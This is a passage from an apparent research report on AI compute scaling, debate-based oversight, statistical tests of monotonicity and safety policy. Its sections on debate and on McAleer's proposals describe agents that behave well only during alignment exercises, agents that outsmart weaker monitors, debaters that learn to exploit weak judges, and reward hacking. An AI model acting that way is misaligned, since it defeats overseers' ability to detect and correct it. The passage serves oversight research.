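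Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques don't make this a strong argument. It also applies only where a few mistakes are tolerable, because retraining can't undo a catastrophe caused by a single bad action.

### Do stronger debaters help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

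| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

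The two smallest changes are indistinguishable from zero. On the programming problems, the strongest debater helped most, but it also had the strongest judge, which may explain part of the gain. A wide gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough, since the third pair had a wider gap than the first and gained nothing. The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

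Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so longer debates would have wasted compute. Elasky and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments relevant to the effect of stronger debaters. Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text the debaters had read, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Engels and others compared four kinds of oversight in 2025 and found that debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. If that holds generally, a developer who gives more compute to the debaters but not to the judge should expect oversight to fail more often.

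The type of judge matters too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges, in panels of three to seven, did not significantly improve accuracy.

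Very weak judges may do better when two models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges scored 6.3% higher on average when the models worked through their disagreement together. Stronger judges did about 3% better with debate.

These experiments used debate to help a judge but didn't train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that did. In one, models got better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the weaker judge. In the other, there was less reward hacking (trying to earn reward without doing the task properly) than with standard training on AI feedback.

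### Should alignment compute grow as well?

The AI researcher Stephen McAleer argues that alignment methods must scale with the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning. He couldn't attend the April 2025 event where he was due to speak, so fellow researcher Noam Brown presented his slides and noted his own disagreements with them (Brown 2025, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*).

McAleer criticises the practice of training a highly capable agent first and adding a little alignment training at the end. The agent might learn to recognise the alignment exercises and behave well only during them. He also expects agents to outsmart the smaller, more trustworthy models that companies use to monitor them. He proposes doing the alignment work during the main reinforcement learning run and using a lot of compute for it.

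One approach is to train a monitor against a generator that searches for behaviour that makes the monitor miss a hack. The monitor learns from each failure. This requires tasks where the developer knows whether the agent cheated, and the monitor may be less reliable on tasks where nobody knows. For those, McAleer proposes methods such as debate. He also wants researchers to create misaligned models deliberately, to find out whether misalignment comes from an exploitable reward or from long training on goal-directed tasks.

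His argument gives a good reason to think that a fixed amount of alignment compute will eventually be too little, but it doesn't show that increasing that compute in step with the agent's training will be enough. More compute helps the monitor catch hacks, but it also helps the generator and the agent find new ones, so the rate of missed hacks could rise or fall when all three budgets grow.

Brown agreed that more capable agents make alignment much harder, but disagreed with McAleer on two points. One was whether high-compute agents are a different kind of problem from earlier language models, as McAleer treated them in the slides. Brown thinks greater capability amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking without making them fundamentally different. If he is right, experiments on smaller models are a better guide to what larger ones will do.

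Brown also thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is the easier task. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest this depends on the task and the pair of models, since some weak judges made good use of a critic and others didn't. The theorems about filters support McAleer's view when a monitor has to stop every harmful request. When a few misses are tolerable, as in the debate safety case, a weaker monitor could be good enough.

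## Testing whether a method is monotone

Without a proof, a developer has to measure a method at several budgets to find out whether it is monotone. Scores vary by chance, so even a method that never gets worse will sometimes score lower at a larger budget. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), best-of-N solved 80.0% of a set of coding tasks with 1,000 tokens and 77.8% with 5,000. A task counted as solved if any sampled answer passed, so on average the score can't fall as the budget grows. There were 15 tasks, each run three times, so the drop came from one extra failure in 45 runs.

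### A test procedure

Suppose a company wants to let users set a model's reasoning budget anywhere from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and has to show that higher settings don't make the answers worse. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, write down the measure of quality, the scoring method and the tolerance, which is the largest fall that wouldn't matter in practice.
2. Choose budgets that double at each step and continue past the intended maximum: 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.
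3. Give the model the same tasks at every budget, in separate runs, and keep everything else fixed.
4. Repeat the runs if the model samples its answers at random.
5. Compare each budget up to 16,000 tokens with every smaller one, and test for a fall.

Doubling the budget at each step suits the way performance often changes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so a test at every multiple of 1,000 tokens would use most of its runs on nearly identical budgets. The company's promise doesn't cover the two budgets above 16,000 tokens, but testing them can reveal a decline that starts just past the limit before anyone raises the limit.

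A tester could save money by doing one long run per task and recording the model's answer at each budget along the way. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) points out that this matches separate runs only if the model's behaviour depends on what has happened so far, not on what it expects later. A model told it has 1,000 tokens may plan differently from one that is 1,000 tokens into a 64,000-token run. If users choose the budget in advance, the test should use separate runs and tell the model its budget if the product would.

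The scoring software needs the same care. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text raised the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%. If longer reasoning makes a model format its answers differently, a rule that misses the new format would lower measured accuracy even if the answers were no worse.

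### Finding no fall and ruling one out

If a larger budget turns 12 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right on a 200-task test, accuracy falls by 3 points. If the two budgets were equally good, a split at least this unfavorable to the larger one would still occur about 12% of the time. The developer could therefore truthfully report no significant drop by the usual 5% standard, even though the data are compatible with a true fall of up to about 6.5 points.

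If a rule requires only "no significant drop", a developer can pass more easily by running a small test, because with 20 tasks hardly any drop would be significant. The rule should instead require the developer to rule out a drop larger than the tolerance, ε. Statisticians call this non-inferiority testing, and drug regulators use it to check that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. The developer calculates a lower confidence limit for the change in quality, and the method passes if that limit is above −ε. A smaller test generally gives a lower limit, which makes passing harder. In the example, the limit is −6.5 points, so the method fails with a tolerance of 2 points.

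A developer has to set the tolerance before seeing the data, or they could choose one just large enough to pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for making automated decisions, uses a tolerance of 2 points and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

AI developers rarely work this way. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, was as good as the original. None came with a numerical tolerance set in advance. He also analysed public test results comparing older models with their compressed versions. In 69% of 1,398 comparisons, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out a 2-point difference. In a newer set of 309 comparisons, the share was 78%.

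To show that a method gets worse, a developer still needs a statistically significant fall. With enough tasks, a fall can be significant but acceptable, such as a drop of half a point when the tolerance is 2 points.

### How many tasks a test needs

Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a fall that isn't there and want an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that is. The number of tasks needed at each budget is then about

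n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v / d²

where d is the size of the fall and v is the variance of the comparison. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%. With different tasks at each budget, v is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With the same tasks at both budgets, v is w + r − d², where w is the share of tasks that turn wrong and r the share that turn right.

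| Change to detect | Design | Needed at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 78% | Different tasks | 5,100 tasks |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 78% | Same tasks: 5% turn wrong, 3% turn right | 1,230 tasks |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 78% | Same tasks: 10% turn wrong, 8% turn right | 2,780 tasks |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 79% | Same tasks: 4.5% turn wrong, 3.5% turn right | 4,940 tasks |
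| Harm rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | Separate trials | 185,000 trials |

Testing both budgets on the same tasks helps because tasks with the same result at both add no noise. It helps more when fewer answers change, and a developer can estimate how many will change by running a small pilot. Singh found that compression typically changed the correctness of 4.8% of answers on GPQA and 14% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. MMLU therefore needed nearly three times as many questions, although its questions are easier. These rates are only a starting point, because changing a reasoning budget may alter more answers than compression does.

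To rule out a fall larger than the tolerance, the developer replaces d with the gap between the tolerance and the true fall. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and 8% of answers change. If quality is really the same at both budgets, the test needs about 1,240 tasks. If quality really rises by a point, 550 are enough, but if it falls by a point, the test needs about 4,900. It's therefore cheap to approve a method that clearly improves and expensive to approve one that is only just good enough. (Singh applies the same formula to two-sided tests, which must rule out a rise as well. There it gives a power of about 60%, not 80%, but a monotonicity rule needs only the one-sided version.)

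Repeated runs can partly replace extra tasks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, notes that a model which samples at random can differ from itself between runs by more than the gap people report between two models. With R runs per task at each budget, the variance becomes

v = v_task + v_run / R

where v_task comes from real differences between tasks in the effect of the budget, and v_run from chance within each task. If v_task is 0.02 and v_run is 0.06, five runs per task cut the requirement from about 1,240 tasks to 500, although the total number of runs doubles. No number of repeats would bring it below about 310 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and repeating the same questions provides no information about the others.

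### Allowing for many budgets

The company's five budgets up to 16,000 tokens form ten pairs. If there are no real falls and the tests are independent, testing each pair for a fall at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is somewhat different here because the pairs share data. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten and test each pair at 0.5%, which raises the number of tasks required in the main example from 1,230 to about 2,300.

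A rule that requires proof of non-inferiority for every pair doesn't need this correction. If one pair has a true fall larger than the tolerance, that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the method also has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good method is more likely to fail by bad luck, because it has to pass ten tests instead of one. Giving it an 80% chance of passing all ten takes up to about 2,700 tasks.

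A developer needs the correction to claim success on some comparisons even if others fail. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed coding models with less compressed ones on 542 tasks, with a tolerance of 3 points. It uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. At two model sizes the corrected p-value was 5.1%, just over the limit, so the study couldn't rule out a 3-point loss with that test.

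Testing every pair of budgets also avoids the bias of comparing each budget only with the best-scoring smaller one, whose high score is probably partly due to luck.

### The fall on GPQA Diamond

*When More Thinking Hurts* reports that R1-32B's accuracy falls by 2.5 points between 10,000 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, or about five questions on the 198-question test. The paper describes deterministic sampling and mentions no repeated runs. However, four of its seven accuracies for this test, including the one at 16,000 tokens, don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers, so the researchers may have averaged over something they don't describe.

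If each score came from a single run, the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report for these two budgets. The last column shows how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the budgets were equally good.

| Turned wrong | Turned right | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3% |
| 6 | 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 5 | 15% |
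| 20 | 15 | 25% |

The fall is significant only if no question went from wrong to right. Even then, a fall after 10,000 tokens is more likely to appear by chance because the researchers identified that point as the peak after seeing the results. Reliably detecting a 2.5-point fall would take about 470 questions if 4.8% of answers change and about 980 if 10% change, both more than GPQA Diamond has.

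The data also don't show that longer reasoning is safe. If ten answers changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the result would be compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about half a point. The method would therefore fail a non-inferiority test with a 2-point tolerance, but a critic couldn't prove a decline either.

The paper reports that a smaller fall, of 0.9 points on 60 AIME problems, is significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to −0.4 points. That interval is implausibly narrow. Each problem is worth 1.7 points, so with one run per problem, a single changed answer would move the score by more than the interval's width.

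### A government evaluation at many budgets

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports one of the broadest evaluations of this kind. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the same tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were right, and five times without. The token limit per attempt ranged from 5 to 30 million. When an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it kept submitting the same one.

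The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the largest one that other evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
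| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The shared tasks, repeated attempts and wide range of budgets meet the needs of a monotonicity test, but the scoring doesn't, because it credited each attempt with its best submission. When the researchers instead scored the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then made it worse. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models kept their correct answers.

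A tester could run the same experiment and score the latest submission at each budget, but the benchmarks would still be too small to test for a tight tolerance. With the variances assumed above, a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each would reliably detect only falls of about 4.4 points or more.

### Beyond the tested range

A test provides direct evidence only about the budgets it covers. The 32-step simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI reports that no model it tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Someone who tested those models only with budgets up to 10 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks, and might have concluded that the budget made no difference.

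Fitting a curve to the results doesn't solve this. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes performance as a series of smooth stretches joined by breaks, where the trend changes. When a small model learned to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples. The researchers could predict later results accurately only if they included some runs with at least 720 examples, which were past the break. They concluded that if a break is sharp enough, even infinitely many runs too far before it aren't enough to predict what follows. Performance improved at that break, but the same limit applies to a sudden decline.

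A gradual change gives more warning, though it can be hard to interpret. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but each increase helped less at large budgets. Beyond that range, performance could level off, fall or keep improving slowly. The operator should therefore enforce a cap at or below the largest tested budget and test again before raising it. The same applies to model size, where U-shaped trends have misled people in both directions.

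A test can also miss falls between the budgets it covers. Testing at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens would miss a fall at 12,000 that has recovered by 16,000. The company could avoid this by offering users only the settings it has tested.

### When the scorer is wrong

The test has to score answers with a measure that the system doesn't optimise, such as human judgments. If it uses the proxy reward that the system optimises, the method can pass while true quality falls. In the main example, people would have to grade answers to about 1,230 tasks at each budget, and they shouldn't know which budget produced which answer.

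Even an independent scorer makes mistakes, and these can hide a fall in accuracy. AISI's researchers used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers on Humanity's Last Exam, then checked a sample with two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini had rejected 22 of 184 right answers, or 12%. With that error rate, a fall from 80% to 78% would look like a fall from 70.4% to 68.6%, and a test with separate task sets would need about 8,500 tasks to detect it instead of 5,100.

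Estimates of rare harms are more sensitive to the opposite mistake. GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, or about 5 in 10,000. But if a safety judge flagged harmless outputs at that rate, harm rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000 would appear as 6 and 7, and the test would need about 800,000 trials per budget instead of 185,000. A better solution is for people to check the flagged outputs, since 185,000 trials at each of two budgets would produce only about 240 in total.

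On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's scores were noisier. They were more than 0.2 too high for 17% of submissions and more than 0.2 too low for 18%, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The researchers expect these errors to cancel out. They do cancel in an average over all submissions, but the evaluation kept each attempt's highest score, which favours submissions the judge overrates. Part of the apparent gain from extra attempts on HealthBench could therefore be judging error.

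### Declines inside a rising average

An average can rise while results on some tasks get worse, and many individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. Of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh analysed, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those, the compressed model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Singh recommends publishing the result for every question so that others can check for these changes.

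A rule can protect particular groups of tasks by requiring a separate test for each, but every group then needs a full-sized sample. Ten groups at 1,230 tasks each would take 12,300 tasks per budget. The developer and the rule-maker also have to name the groups in advance, because a critic who searches 20 unrelated groups with no real declines has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" fall.

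### Tests and proofs

A proof can cover budgets that nobody has tried and groups of tasks that nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Can a developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best answer so far never lowers quality | The judge always picks the better answer | A program can check some answers exactly; for other judges, only the error rate |
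| Stopping training early prevents a fall in true reward | The true reward is within a known angle of the proxy | Roughly, from expert ratings |
| Pessimistic sampling keeps its floor at large N | The reward model's error and the coverage are known | The error, from human ratings of ordinary answers; the coverage, only if good answers are known |
| Bengio's Predictor stays safe throughout training | Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them much | Not directly |

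Measuring an assumption can miss rare errors, just as testing can miss rare harms. In the earlier best-of-N example, the reward model misjudged only one answer in a thousand, so people who rated 500 ordinary answers would have a 61% chance of seeing no mistake. If they saw none, the developer would estimate the error as zero, and the proof would appear to allow any number of samples. It would take about 3,000 ratings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

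A proof also applies to the method as written, which may differ from the program that people run. For example, the practical version of TRPO replaces the penalty in its theorem with a cap to make training practical, and loses the guarantee. A test runs the finished program, including any such shortcuts and programming errors. A rule-maker who accepts a proof should still ask for a test at the budgets people will use, and for the number of ratings behind each measured assumption.

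## What the requirement costs and where a weaker one will do

Requiring monotonicity has drawbacks even for a method that would never have got worse with more compute. Tests and proofs take work, and the cautious version of a method often performs less well.

### What a developer gives up

The requirement most directly lowers peak performance. When Karwowski and colleagues stopped training early enough to rule out a fall in performance, their agents lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average. Pessimistic sampling with a strong reward model improved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 53.2%, compared with 63.7% for plain best-of-N. Caution reduces performance most when rare, high-scoring answers really are good, so Best-of-Tails adjusts the degree of caution for each prompt.

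Data that a developer holds back for testing can't train the current model. In the method of Bousquet and colleagues, at most a seventh of the examples train the latest candidate. People may also have to grade the test answers. Testing five budgets on 1,230 tasks produces 6,150 answers, and if each takes ten minutes to grade (an invented figure), the grading takes 1,025 hours.

Keeping the best answer so far means running the smaller budgets too, which nearly doubles the compute. An operator who can't use more compute has to halve the largest run instead. On GPQA Diamond, R1-32B scored 54.8% with a single run of 8,000 tokens. If the operator splits roughly the same compute into runs of 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens, the longest run scores 48.2%, and a judge would have to make up 6.6 points by choosing well among the three answers to match the single run. With 16,000 tokens, a single run scores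 53.1%, while the longest run in the split scores 54.8%. The extra runs are therefore most useful past the length at which accuracy peaks, but an operator who knew that length could stop there.

Tests also delay releases. AI companies' recent safety delays had other causes, but they show how long a company may be willing to wait. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. For a company that releases a model every six months, waiting 60 to 90 days before release would take up a third to a half of the time between models. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic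 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The drawback that is hardest to estimate is the loss of good methods that nobody can prove anything about. After Nau's proofs of lookahead pathology, nobody could prove that chess was an exception, so a rule that demanded a proof would have kept chess programs from searching deeply and made them play worse. Today the same rule would exclude pretraining, and therefore every large language model. Accepting tests instead of proofs avoids this, but then the guarantee covers only what was tested.

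### Passing the rule without improving

A program that stops after 1,000 tokens, whatever budget the user sets, meets the monotonicity requirement. Stopping there is good design if quality peaks at 1,000 tokens, but if the answers would have kept improving, customers who choose a higher budget gain nothing. Measured quality is flat across budgets in both cases, so an inspector has to run the model without the stopping rule to tell them apart.

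Developers can also comply by making a lower setting worse. Suppose a system scores 80 on low effort, 84 on medium and 82 on high. Improving the high setting may take months of research, while reducing the medium setting to 82 takes an afternoon. The system would then pass, but everyone who uses the medium setting would be worse off. To prevent this, a rule-maker can require each setting to do at least as well as it did in the previous release.

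An easier trick is to swap the labels "medium" and "high". Scores then rise with the label, although the setting now called "high" uses less compute than the one called "medium". The rule should therefore define budgets by the tokens or arithmetic operations actually used. A developer might also call every larger budget a new product, leaving no earlier score to compare it with, or choose a measure such as pass@k, which can't fall as k grows.

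Requiring quality to rise with every increase in compute would stop programs from ignoring compute, but it would also ban any system that has already reached the best possible score. A minimum score at each compute budget is a better addition because it doesn't force a good method to keep improving, and a developer can't meet it by making the lower settings worse.

### Four rules for one system

Suppose a hospital uses a program to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and staff choose how long it reasons. Its developer has tested it at budgets up to 16,000 tokens. The table also includes the program's true accuracy at two larger budgets, where nobody has measured it.

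| Reasoning budget (tokens) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 (untested) | 64,000 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions judged correctly | 70% | 78% | 85% | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% |

A literal monotonicity requirement would block this program because its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. The developer could comply by making the program stop at 8,000 tokens, which would keep accuracy at 90% at every higher setting.

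The program would meet a guarantee to score at least 75% from 2,000 tokens upwards throughout the tested range. It falls below 75% at 64,000 tokens, but without a test there, nobody would know until it had misjudged a lot of prescriptions.

A hard cap at 16,000 tokens allows the two-point dip but prevents the much larger falls at higher budgets. If the rule instead requires a retest before the budget reaches four times the tested maximum, the hospital can go to 32,000 tokens without retesting. Accuracy would then be 80%, and the developer would discover the problem only when testing at 64,000.

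| Rule | What it prevents | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal monotonicity | Every fall in quality | An inspector with test results, within the tested range; beyond it, only someone who can check a proof and its assumptions | Developers game it, or a good method fails for lack of a proof |
| Floor guarantee | Quality below the floor | The same people | Quality can fall a long way before it reaches the floor, and a proof may not give the floor's exact level |
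| Hard cap | Use at untested budgets | Whoever runs the servers; a regulator can inspect their records | Users run the model elsewhere, or combine several runs |
| Retest at a set factor | Large increases in compute without a new test | A regulator or auditor with access to compute records | Quality falls between tests, or the developer tests late or badly |

The choice of factor is a trade-off between the cost of testing and the size of the gaps. If the budget grows by a total factor G and the developer retests at every factor f, the number of tests is

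ln G / ln f

Going from 16,000 to about a million tokens is a 64-fold increase, which takes three tests if you test at every quadrupling and six if you test at every doubling. Testing at every doubling would have revealed the fall to 80% before the hospital used 32,000 tokens.

Capping compute and retesting at each new level before raising the cap closes these gaps. This is probably the best default for a company that runs its own model, because it requires no proof and nobody uses the system at an untested budget.

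### When someone else sets the budget

A cap works only if the developer controls the compute. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model for as long as they like. The developer can include a limit in the accompanying software, but users can delete it. Raising the compute budget took no particular skill in AISI's cyber tests, so the concern extends to non-experts.

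Monotonicity is no easier to enforce on open-weight models. Most of the methods that provide it, such as keeping the best answer, sampling cautiously or stopping once the answer settles, are in the software around the model, and a user who downloads the parameters can leave that software out. The developer can't recall the copies if a later test goes badly. Testing is therefore useful before release, with as much compute as a determined user could obtain, while the developer can still decide whether to publish the parameters at all.

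When a company hosts the model and lets users choose a thinking budget, the cap limits each request but not the user's total. A user can make ten requests of 16,000 tokens and keep the answer they like best, which is best-of-10 with the user as the scorer. They can also paste each answer into the next request to get 160,000 tokens of reasoning on one problem. A daily limit per account would prevent some of this, but it would also restrict ordinary heavy users, and people could avoid it by opening more accounts.

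A company should therefore test the model in the ways people will use it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies' tests to match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One suggested way to do this is to adjust run-time compute.

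### What laws and company policies require

Neither the EU code nor Anthropic's current policy requires monotonicity. Both are closer to a retest rule, though neither specifies the factor by which compute must grow before a retest.

The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Companies must run light tests at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as points defined by training compute or run-time compute. They must also update their safety report if a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because run-time compute increases. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

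A company could turn this into a cap on the reasoning budget. Its report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and "a reasoning budget above 16,000 tokens" could be one of them. Exceeding that budget would then require an update to the report. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for tests that underestimate the model. But nothing in the code would prevent a two-point drop in the hospital program's accuracy.

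The code also lets a company skip the regular six-monthly update for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This condition resembles monotonicity from one model to the next, but a company only has to meet it if it wants to skip the update.

Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign it are presumed to comply with the law. Others may comply in different ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

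The AI Act decides which models to cover with a compute threshold: it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected the rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A retest factor goes out of date more slowly than a fixed threshold because it is relative to the last model tested.

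Anthropic used to have such a factor. From October 2024, it reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements made after pretraining, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency raises it ninefold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the same trigger in the policy's May 2025 version.

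The earliest version also asked for a buffer: tests should show that a model would still be well short of a dangerous capability if its effective compute grew sixfold. Since the next test was due after a fourfold increase, a model with that buffer should still have been below the threshold by then. This would have been a sensible way to cover the gap between tests, but Anthropic couldn't make it work. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't make such predictions with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the most from a model, such as best-of-N, and one round finished three days late.

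Anthropic dropped the buffer and doubled the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. The policy in force since July 2026 has no compute trigger. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic also commits to a strong attempt to keep lasting changes to its safeguards from significantly increasing risk, which is a little like monotonicity over time instead of over compute.

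OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now uses the compute thresholds set by law, while its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious risks, doesn't depend on them. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

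To enforce a retest rule, outsiders would need access to a company's compute records. Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes audits, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on testing and auditing, with evaluators embedded inside companies. These evaluators could check when compute grew and whether the company then retested.

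### Is it worth requiring?

Monotonicity is most valuable when nobody can measure quality at the largest budget and mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the owner of an electricity grid wants an AI system to manage it with far more compute than anyone has tested. Testing larger budgets to find where quality peaks could cause a blackout. Extrapolating from smaller budgets isn't safe either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A proof of monotonicity would extend the safety found at a small budget to all larger ones.

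A simple calculation shows why irreversible mistakes matter so much. Suppose each decision made with the larger budget either gains g, compared with the smaller budget, or loses L, and the chance of the loss is p. The larger budget is worthwhile on average only if

p < g/(g + L)

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 20, p can be as high as 9%, and about 30 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that p is lower. With a loss of 10,000, p has to be below 0.02%, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 15,000 trials without a failure. The owner may not be able to run that many at the largest budget, and a single failure during testing could be a disaster.

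However, this argument for monotonicity assumes that nobody can test the system at the top compute budget, so it supports requiring a proof, not a test. The proof's assumptions must also hold at that budget, and the proof must cover the chance of serious harm in each decision, not only average quality. Even with such a proof, the owner could choose not to use the larger budget, so monotonicity is worth requiring only if there is a strong reason to go beyond the tested range.

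The best argument against the requirement is that capping compute near a known peak gives the same safety with less work. If the hospital caps its program at 8,000 tokens, it gets 90% accuracy, the same as the monotone version would give at higher settings. The developer needs good evidence about that one budget, but doesn't have to compare every pair of budgets or prove anything about the rest. A cap can also work when the estimate of the peak is somewhat off. R1-32B scored highest on GPQA Diamond at 10,000 tokens, and a cap at 8,000 would have lowered its score by 0.8 points.

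This argument fails if the peak moves from one problem to the next, as it did on MATH-500. A peak measured on last year's prescriptions may also be wrong for new drugs. And a cap works only if the operator is willing to keep it when a competitor offers a larger budget.

Competition is also a problem for strict rules. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The same could happen if only careful developers accepted a monotonicity requirement. That is a reason to apply the requirement to every developer, but not necessarily to weaken it.

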